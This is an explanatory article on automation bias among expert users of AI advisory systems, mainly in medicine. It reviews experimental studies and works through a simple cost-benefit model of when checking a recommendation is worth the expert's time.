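# Automation bias and the cost of checking AI advice for expert users

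## What are automation bias and the cost of checking?

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of adequate checking, so that the person repeats the machine's errors. Researchers first studied it in aviation, and later in medicine and other professions where trained people work with advisory systems, which recommend or warn but leave the decision to the person. The cost of checking is the time, effort and skill needed to find out whether a recommendation is correct. An expert who fully checked every recommendation would gain little from having the system.

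Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, used the following hypothetical case in an experiment with general practitioners in the UK. A 28-year-old woman who is five months pregnant sees her doctor about oval red patches on her chest, back and limbs. She has been camping, remembers a lot of insect bites, and has had a week of headache, fever and aches. The preliminary diagnosis is Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks carry, and the doctor plans to prescribe the antibiotic amoxicillin. The prescribing software instead recommends doxycycline, an antibiotic that is unsuitable for pregnant women. Goddard's materials give amoxicillin as the right answer and doxycycline as the wrong one.

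If the doctor switches to doxycycline, the switch is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. Because the doctor's own first choice was right, it is also a negative consultation, which means changing a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing advice. A doctor who had no idea what to prescribe and took doxycycline from the screen would make only a commission error.

Many systems give warnings but no recommendations. Suppose the doctor forgets that the patient is pregnant and enters doxycycline, no warning appears, and the prescription goes out. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

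Perhaps the software had been right for months and the doctor had stopped reading its output closely. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because a system that rarely errs needs less watching than one that errs daily. Complacency means monitoring a reliable system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. It is hard to distinguish from automation bias in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

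Verification cost is the time, effort and skill that a check requires. It is low for the pregnant patient, because the doctor only has to keep one fact in mind and look up one drug. It is higher for another of Goddard's patients, a 45-year-old man with an intermittently irregular heartbeat. To see that warfarin, a blood thinner, is the wrong drug for him, the doctor must estimate his risk of stroke from his age and history, notice that he has no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke, and know what the guidance recommends at that level of risk. Verification complexity is the number of information sources and mental steps that a check requires, and it can differ greatly between two recommendations that look alike on the screen.

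Ideally, the doctor would show appropriate reliance, following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The usual terms for the two ways of falling short, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of a system that would have helped, and they say false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one prescription in a thousand contains a harmful combination, and an alarm catches every such case but also goes off for 1% of the safe prescriptions. The doctor then sees about ten false alarms for every true one, and has to make about eleven checks to find one error. It is understandable for a doctor to start ignoring such an alarm,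 but that doctor will miss the true one when it comes. Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left working with it.

### Where the ideas come from

The last of those complaints is older than the term automation bias. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and gets the new tasks of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

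Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Losing the ability to do a task, and so to check it, through lack of practice is called deskilling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

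She argues that people are also poor at monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more exactly, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, but the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough for that decision. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also cited a 1980 experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without one. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking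 the computer added to their workload. This early example of verification cost implies that advice can do harm even when nobody follows it.

The vigilance findings apply less directly to a doctor using a prescribing system, because the doctor is not watching a dial that rarely moves for hours. The points about losing skill and about judging a system that may be better than the person judging it still apply fully.

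Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on research for NASA, coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. They defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five of the group's experiments, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. People make a commission error, by her definition, when they follow the machine without looking at the other available information, or when they see that this information contradicts the machine and follow the machine anyway.

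Later authors often define the term more loosely. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, describe it as a tendency to over-rely on automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use nearly the same words about people who work with AI systems, and add that the bias can erode users' ability to control those systems meaningfully. Mosier and Skitka described a way of thinking, so under their definition a doctor who accepts correct advice without checking the patient's record shows automation bias even though no harm follows. Defining the bias as over-reliance instead requires a standard for how much reliance is right. Most experimenters avoid setting that standard by counting errors, so they detect the bias only when the advice is wrong.

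### How researchers measure it

Experimenters write the advice themselves and plant errors in it, because in ordinary practice nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. In Goddard's study, 26 general practitioners each dealt with 20 patients, for a total of 520 decisions. The simulated system gave wrong advice in 156 of them. For each patient, the doctor first wrote a prescription unaided, then saw the advice and could revise it.

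A before-and-after design like this one reveals negative consultations, in which a right prescription becomes wrong after the advice. There were 27 of these, while 68 wrong prescriptions became right, so the number of correct prescriptions rose from 262 to 303. It is common in this literature for advice to help on balance but also introduce some errors.

The 27 negative consultations are 5.2% of all decisions but 17.3% of the decisions in which the advice was wrong. Even the second figure understates susceptibility, because only doctors who started with a right answer could switch away from it. If the doctors were right at first in about half of the 156 wrong-advice cases, as they were overall, they switched to a wrong answer in about one in three of those cases. The count also excludes doctors who switched from one wrong drug to the wrong drug the system recommended.

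A rate per decision also depends on how many errors the experimenter planted. If Goddard's system had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, doctors with the same habits would have produced far fewer negative consultations per hundred decisions. She found rates of 6% to 11% in earlier studies but noted that those papers did not discuss how reliable their systems were. This makes their rates hard to compare with hers or with one another.

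Researchers still use this measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI algorithm. They report a negative consultation rate of about 7%. The two-week gap makes it harder for people to repeat a remembered answer, but some estimates would have shifted in that time even without AI.

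An estimate on a scale can also move part of the way towards the advice, and a count of right and wrong answers does not register that. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard index for it, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. The index measures how far someone moved, not whether they should have, so a high value is a sign of automation bias only if the advice was poor.

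### Why the comparison group matters

An error rate under wrong advice means little by itself, because people also make errors without AI advice. The invented figures below are for one group of doctors who worked through three equally difficult sets of cases.

| Condition | Cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 100 | 30 |
| Right advice | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong advice | 100 | 50 |

Wrong advice adds 40 errors per hundred cases compared with right advice, and 20 compared with no advice. The larger figure combines the harm that wrong advice does with the help that right advice would have given. Only the comparison with no advice isolates the harm, and it requires an unaided baseline, which is a measure of how the same people perform the same task without the system. A hospital can use the comparison with right advice to see how much its doctors' results would depend on the quality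 of the software. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to install the system, because that also depends on how often it is wrong. If it were wrong in one case out of ten, these doctors would make 14 errors per hundred cases with it and 30 without it.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees enter lists of medicines into a simulated prescribing system. Each list contained one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. Depending on the scenario, the system gave no alerts, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, or missed it and flagged a safe one instead.

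With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and wrong alerts raised it to 77.8%. The rate with wrong alerts was therefore 69.5 percentage points higher than with correct alerts and 28.7 points higher than with no alerts. The choice of comparison hardly matters for commission errors, which here meant leaving out a safe medicine. Students made these errors 7.4% of the time with no alerts, 5.3% with correct alerts and 64.3% with false alerts, so the gap is 59.0 points compared with correct alerts and 56.9 compared with no alerts. Few people leave out a safe medicine unless something prompts them to, so correct alerts can't reduce these errors much.

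The students had a drug reference inside the system, and the experimenters had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always double-check. In the scenarios without alerts, which served as the baseline, the students knew that no system was checking their work. The difference from the baseline therefore includes any drop in vigilance that occurred because they thought a system was also checking.

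Some designs have no unaided baseline for commission errors. Skitka's group could compare students with and without an automated monitoring aid only on omission errors, because the group counted a commission error as a response that matched a wrong directive, and students without the aid received no directives. Goddard used a third comparison, with the person's own answer before the advice. This removes differences between individuals, but it makes people commit to an answer first. In a real consultation, the doctor may see the recommendation before forming a view, so the results could differ.

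### Why expert users are a special case

Many of the early experiments used undergraduates, who could consult the instruments in front of them but had no professional knowledge with which to judge the machine's advice. By contrast, a general practitioner knows, or can quickly find out, that doxycycline is unsuitable in pregnancy, and so could in principle catch advice to prescribe it to a pregnant patient. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both naive and expert participants. Experts also can't always rely on what they already know. Before seeing any advice, the doctors in Goddard's study were right about half the time on scenarios she had chosen to be of medium or high difficulty. For those patients, a doctor's own opinion is a weak test of the software's, and a proper check requires an outside source.

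Checking advice takes time, and experts at work have little to spare. Rosbach and colleagues call time pressure pervasive in routine pathology. Participants in Goddard's pilot, working at a computer with nobody waiting, needed 20 to 30 minutes for 20 patients, or 60 to 90 seconds each. If looking up a drug took one more minute, checking every recommendation would nearly double the time.

The expert also signs off on the decision and is responsible for it. Rosbach and colleagues explain that clinics use AI to support doctors rather than replace them, partly because the law on liability for machine errors is unresolved. Ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment therefore stays with the medical professional. Bainbridge had described the same position in the control room. She counted monitoring among the worst kinds of job, very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire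 or keep up the qualities that the responsibility demands.

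## When is it worth an expert's time to check a recommendation?

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. That depends on how long the check takes, how often the advice is wrong, how likely the check is to reveal an error, and how much harm the error would do. The simple model below combines these quantities, measuring harm in minutes of the expert's time.

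| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Minutes to do the task unaided | 10 |
| r | Minutes to read the advice | 1 |
| v | Minutes to check the advice | 6 |
| w | Minutes to correct an error that the check has revealed | 10 |
| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 5% |
| d | Chance that a check reveals an error, if there is one | 0.8 |
| L | Loss avoided by correcting the error, in minutes | varies |

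The example values are invented, and they describe a slower task than the prescriptions in Goddard's pilot.

An expert who checks every recommendation always spends r and v. The expert spends w only when the advice is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability p·d. Checked advice therefore saves time only if

r + v + p·d·w < u

In the example, checked advice takes 1 + 6 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.4 minutes, which is 2.6 minutes less than working unaided. Accepting the advice without a check would save 9 minutes, so checking uses up about 70% of the time the system could have saved. Nearly all of that lost time is v, the 6 minutes spent on the check itself. An expert who checked every recommendation would still need 7 minutes per task if the system were never wrong, so more accurate advice would save that expert at most 0.4 minutes.

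The other comparison is between checking and blind acceptance. A check costs v + p·d·w on average, and on average it avoids a loss of p·d·L. It pays only if

p·d·L > v + p·d·w

which is the same as L > v ÷ (p·d) + w. In the example, L has to exceed 160 minutes. If the advice is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the threshold rises to 1,510 minutes, or about 25 hours. A misspelt name in a letter is not worth six minutes of checking at either error rate. A drug that could kill the patient is worth it at both, because the harm is far greater than 25 hours of a doctor's time. The difficult cases lie in between, and there a better system can make it sensible to stop checking.

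A detection rate of 0.8 may be optimistic. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (false or invented statements) in medical information from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The study used simulated encounters, and experienced doctors might have caught more. With a detection rate of 15.8%, the threshold for the six-minute check in the example would rise from 160 minutes to about 770.

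| Situation | Change from the example | Minutes with checked advice | Checking pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | none | 7.4 | 160 |
| Rarer errors | p = 0.5% | 7.0 | 1,510 |
| A check that usually fails | d = 0.158 | 7.1 | 770 |
| A quick check | v = 1 | 2.4 | 35 |
| Checking by redoing the task | v = 10, w = 0 | 11.0 | 250 |

In the last row, the expert can check the advice only by redoing the whole task. Correcting an error then takes no extra time, because the expert already has an answer. But the total is 11 minutes, compared with 10 without the advice. The advice may still be useful as a second opinion.

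Even when the stakes are high, an expert may do better to ignore the system than to check its advice. In the example, checks miss a fifth of the errors, so 1% of the checked recommendations are still wrong. An expert who never made a mistake unaided should work alone whenever an error would waste more than 260 minutes, because the 2.6 minutes saved by using checked advice would not make up for a 1% risk of losing that much. Few experts are that accurate, though, and one who makes mistakes on more than 1% of unaided tasks would be both faster and more accurate with checked advice. This assumes that checks rarely lead experts to reject good advice, a kind of mistake the model leaves out.

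### What makes a check long or short

Ashoo divides checking an AI system's medical answer into three parts. A source check determines whether the cited references exist and contain what the system attributes to them. An interpretation check determines whether the system has understood the references, including their limitations, their conflicts with other findings, and the patients they excluded. A synthesis check determines whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the particular patient.

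Suppose a system recommends a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman with severe kidney disease and cites a clinical trial. The doctor can find the trial and the relevant passage in a minute or so. It takes longer to read the methods and notice that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. To decide whether the drug is still right for her, the doctor has to weigh the trial against other studies, her risks of stroke and bleeding, and her frequent falls. Ashoo points out that every citation can be genuine and every statement defensible while the final recommendation is wrong. The doctor may then have to reconstruct the whole argument independently, and Ashoo asks how much work the system has saved in that case.

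An expert can shorten v by checking only the sources, but this also lowers d, because a source check reveals only invented or misquoted references. If it took one minute and caught 10% of the errors in the example, it would be worthwhile only when L exceeded 210 minutes. The six-minute check is worthwhile from 160 minutes, so the source check would give less benefit per minute spent.

The way a recommendation is written also affects v, the time it takes to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. Readers can often get a first idea of whether a result is new or important from the abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. To find out whether it is valid, they have to identify the claims, find the evidence for each one, work out the unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence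 supports the claims. Ordinary prose hides many of these connections, so every reader who wants to verify the argument has to rebuild a structure the author already worked out. Similarly, if 50 doctors receive the same recommendation and each spends six minutes checking it, they spend five hours between them.

Some tasks are much quicker to check than to do. A programmer can test AI-written code in seconds, even if the code would have taken an hour to write. The test reveals only the faults it triggers, so a quick check may also have a low chance of catching an error, but the programmer still learns something about the code without rewriting it. A doctor has no comparable test for most diagnoses. Checking one properly means going through the patient's history, looking at the examination findings and considering what else could explain them, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis.

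### Do explanations make checking cheaper?

Designers often have a system explain its recommendation, hoping users will notice when the explanation is wrong. In the model, an explanation helps users do this if it lowers v or raises d. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI.

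Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one the path from the start led to. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

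The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. This fits the model, because a small maze is easy to solve by eye, so the route saves little effort. A large maze is slow to solve, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is still fairly quick.

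The format of the explanation also affected over-reliance. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right"), and participants had to trace it on the maze themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the drawn route and no lower than with no explanation. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it went through a wall. Participants accepted none of the wrong answers, although only 15 people saw this version.

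With large mazes, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer also led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. The drawn route lowered v and the higher bonus raised L, and people accepted fewer wrong answers in both cases. However, the participants were not experts, and the explanation for a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake, which is often not the case with real explanations.

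Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let them verify the answer. Their table of earlier research covers 29 combinations of study and task, and they looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Explanations allowed verification in only five combinations, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 did too, but in those three people also achieved it without explanations, from the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, using studies whose results were already published, so the pattern supports their theory but is not an independent test of it.

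Most of the explanations in these studies show which features of a case influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects. A reader can't tell from that passage whether the reviewer liked the film. To check the classification, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the original task. But if a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer from the highlighted passage alone.

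Even a maze becomes hard to check if the task is to say which of its three exits is nearest. A drawn route to one exit proves that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only from seeing the shortest routes to all three. Much expert advice is similar. A recommendation of the best drug for a patient is also a claim about the other drugs, so evidence for the recommended drug is not enough to confirm the recommendation.

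In some tasks, no explanation could let an expert fully check a recommendation by the time the decision is due. Fok and Weld mention predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, which depends partly on things that neither the judge nor the AI can observe. The judge can check that the system used the right age and criminal record, but not that its prediction is correct.

### The cost of producing advice and the cost of checking it

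AI systems can lower the cost of producing a recommendation without making it any cheaper to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic theory around this difference (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They assign each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. For the cost to verify, they use this formula:

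cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn whether a result is right. It is milliseconds for a coding error that the computer rejects, and years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, because the person who approved the result remains responsible for it throughout. Experience helps an expert judge the result sooner, but it also raises the expert's wage. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, the more experienced expert's check takes half as long but costs 50% more.

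Catalini and colleagues compare the cost to verify with a verification budget, which is the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. If a machine can do the task for less than a human wage but verification would exceed the budget, the firm has a reason to use the machine's output unchecked. They expect the number of such tasks to grow, because computing power can increase much faster than the supply of experienced people. They also warn against using AI to verify AI, since two systems may miss the same errors.

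The formula is a theoretical assumption, and it differs from the simpler model in an important way, which is how it treats delayed feedback. A doctor might need six minutes to check a prescription whose effects will take a year to appear. Feedback latency would make that check look extremely burdensome, but v would still be six minutes. The delay matters more for p, because a doctor who learns about mistakes a year later has little idea how often the system is wrong today.

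In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of writing and checking false or misleading news articles. Seven AI models wrote the articles, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fact-checked them using web searches. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, which is 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because writing cost 4.34 cents with Gemini and 0.13 cents with Grok. The cost of checking stayed between 15 and 22 cents for all seven models.

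These costs are for machine fact-checking. About 11 seconds of work by an expert who costs $60 an hour would cost 17.86 cents, so the ratio for human checking would probably be far higher. The system also had access only to public information and could not settle claims that required expert advice or private records. But the researchers had asked for misleading articles, and honest advice with clear references might be easier to check.

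### Are skipped checks a bias or a sensible economy?

In the worked example, an expert who skips the check when an error would waste 100 minutes is acting sensibly, but will still accept a wrong recommendation in one case out of 20. An experimenter who counts accepted errors would record each of these as automation bias, so the count alone cannot show whether the expert was wrong to skip the check.

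The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to research on complacency on the grounds that a missed fault does not prove a person was complacent. Someone who monitors several instruments has to divide attention between them, and would miss some faults even if they divided it perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher must work out the optimal rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on how accident investigations use the concept, includes a similar account in which operators weigh the lower workload of reduced monitoring against the risk that the automation will fail.

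Researchers have tried to calculate the optimal rate of checking. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early standard based on the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing. The theorem implies that an observer has to sample a signal more than twice per cycle of its fastest variation to follow it. If a pressure reading takes at least ten minutes to rise and fall, an operator who looks slightly more often than every five minutes is checking enough. This standard accounts for how fast the reading can change, but not for the time and effort of looking or the harm from a missed fault.

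Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did include costs. They modelled a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier research. People with constantly reliable automation divided their attention in a more costly way than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with the earlier conclusion that complacency explained this group's poor monitoring. In their model, the optimal rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the worked example above, reliability makes a great difference. Even with an explicit standard, whether someone counts as complacent can depend on which costs the modeller includes.

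The usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard at the time of the decision. Two loan applicants may have identical records and receive identical recommendations, yet only one repays the loan. By the outcome standard, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other. Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the system can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even though the system will eventually make a mistake.

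The maze experiments give this side of the dispute some support. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking. Blind acceptance also seems to have cost their participants very little. The AI was wrong on roughly one maze in four or five, so with a 50-cent bonus, a perfect check would have earned a participant 10 to 13 cents per maze on average, or about half a minute's pay at the standard rate of $4 for 20 minutes. With a one-cent bonus, it would have earned less than a second's pay. Accepting the AI's answer to a large maze without checking it was reasonable given these bonuses and the standard pay.

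But people who respond to costs and rewards can still check too little, because they may be wrong about p. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, a common mistake in which people judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and ignore how common it is in general. They use Bayes' rule to show what a person should do with a system's suggestion:

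P(H given E) = recall × P(H) ÷ [recall × P(H) + false positive rate × P(not H)]

H is the hypothesis, for example that a patient has a certain disease, and E is the system's suggestion that H is true. P(H) is the base rate, the probability of H before the system gives its suggestion. Recall is the share of patients with the disease that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease that it flags.

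Suppose 20 patients out of 1,000 have the disease, and the system has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so 18 of its 116 flags are right, or about 16%. This means p is about 84% when the system flags a patient and about 0.2% when it does not. With the other values from the worked example, a check on a flagged patient is worthwhile if L exceeds 19 minutes, and a check on an unflagged patient is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 3,300 minutes. A doctor who knows that the system is "90% accurate" might assume that p is 10% for every patient, which gives a threshold of 85 minutes in both cases. The doctor will then tend to check too few of the flagged patients and too many of the others.

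Mikhaylova and colleagues offer a theoretical argument, and a doctor could also misjudge p without neglecting base rates, because personal experience is a poor guide when errors are uncommon. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and checks reveal 80% of its errors, a doctor who checks 20 recommendations has a 44% chance of finding no error at all. That doctor could easily conclude that the system is almost always right. If the doctor then stops checking, they will get little warning if an update makes the system worse. The model counts only the error that a check might catch today, so it undervalues checks that help the expert estimate p.

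The expert may also bear only part of L. Suppose an uncorrected error would lead to a total loss of 1,000 minutes, 900 for the patient and 100 for the doctor. The check in the worked example is clearly worthwhile for the two of them together, but the doctor's own loss is below the threshold of 160 minutes. A doctor who considered only that loss would skip the check, even with a perfect estimate of p.

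## Why do people miss errors they could have caught?

An expert who skips a check may have judged, perhaps rightly, that it was not worth the time. But people also miss errors when a check would have taken very little time or effort, and sometimes when they have just done one. Suppose a doctor's software recommends doxycycline for a pregnant patient. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to decide to look further, open the right information and take in what it says. A doctor who misses it may still learn from the outcome that the software makes mistakes. Experimenters have found people failing at each of these points.

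### Deciding whether to look

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

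After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. They could therefore see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, which suggests that a good record is not the only thing that leads people to stop looking. People may see less reason to look again at a routine whose reliability never changes, whether it is good or bad. Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model casts doubt on whether such people check less than they should, but not on whether they miss more failures.

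One explanation for the decline in checking is learned carelessness. Skipping a check saves effort and usually does no harm, because the advice is usually right. Each harmless skip makes the next one more likely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop that can strengthen itself, and assume that a failure of the automation starts a stronger loop in the opposite direction.

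In two experiments, engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and the student ordered a repair. To check the diagnosis, the student could click on tank levels, valve flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The students had hours of training beforehand, and the experimenters warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

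In the second experiment, the number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before its first wrong one had no significant effect on whether students followed the wrong one, although a longer run should leave people more exposed if carelessness grows with each success. The aid gave 88 students either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before it failed. Among students who had never seen it fail, six out of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three out of 22 after 20. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. But Manzey and colleagues point out that careless habits develop over months and years in real work, so a session of a few hours is a weak test of them.

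### Choosing what to look at

The essential readings differed from fault to fault, so the first experiment also measured how verification complexity affects checking. For the simplest faults, two readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis, and students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps. This fell to 93.1% for faults that required three or four readings, and to 91.1% for the hardest faults, which required two readings and two test interventions in the system.

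The shortfall on the hardest faults was largest among students whose aid also carried out the repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. Most of them opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. They took an average of 20.9 seconds to reach a correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds for students who had to do the repair themselves, even though all the aids gave the same diagnoses. They seem to have become less willing to do manual work for the check after handing over the manual work of the repair.

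Many medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed wrong alerts even though they had no other task to perform at the same time. Neither scenario complexity nor interruptions affected this, although the researchers had expected both to make it worse. In every type of scenario, wrong alerts raised omission errors by at least 24.5 percentage points and commission errors by at least 51.7, compared with no alerts. Automation bias therefore does not require competing tasks, although they can contribute to it. Across the literature, the bias seems to be associated with the mental load of the decision itself, but this is hard to establish because studies report it in such different ways.

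Prescribing and life support may differ because a complicated case does not always need a complicated check. A student with a long list of medicines still has to look up the suspicious one in the same drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used data from the prescribing experiment to measure how much the students used these references. Students spent a smaller share of their time viewing the references when they had alerts than when they did not. When the alerts were wrong, students who verified less made more errors. This second finding is a correlation, so it could partly reflect differences between careful and careless students.

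Overload is a doubtful explanation for the missed references. Students who made omission errors reported a lower mental load than those who did not, which suggests they put too little effort into the task. Doctors who seem unhurried may likewise be failing to check.

### Looking without seeing

People sometimes open the right information and still miss the error. In the first life-support experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one, at the end of the fourth block. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In a control group without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore well within the students' ability, and the wrong diagnosis caused most of the errors.

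Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped any of the information needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. This surprised the researchers, because in their group's earlier studies few people who checked everything had made the error.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Students who missed it spent the same time on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at directly.

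In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid's diagnosis but accepted it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. By contrast, only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

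Three of the students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The students may have paid no attention to the reading and guessed it from the diagnosis, or the diagnosis may have affected how they read the display. Manzey and colleagues favour inattention, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, but the data come from too few people to rule out the other explanation.

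The other possibility resembles anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgements towards it. Experimenters cannot tell from the weight of advice whether a person was anchored or reasonably decided to average two opinions. To separate anchoring from other causes, they would have to vary whether people see the advice before or after the evidence.

People can still miss an AI's errors when its advice appears next to the evidence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified 60 images of tissue by the proportions of dark and light cells. A simulated AI's label appeared directly above each image, so participants could check it by looking at the image below. The label was wrong for all ten images that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, cite this experiment among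 several in which people did not sufficiently correct an AI's mistakes.

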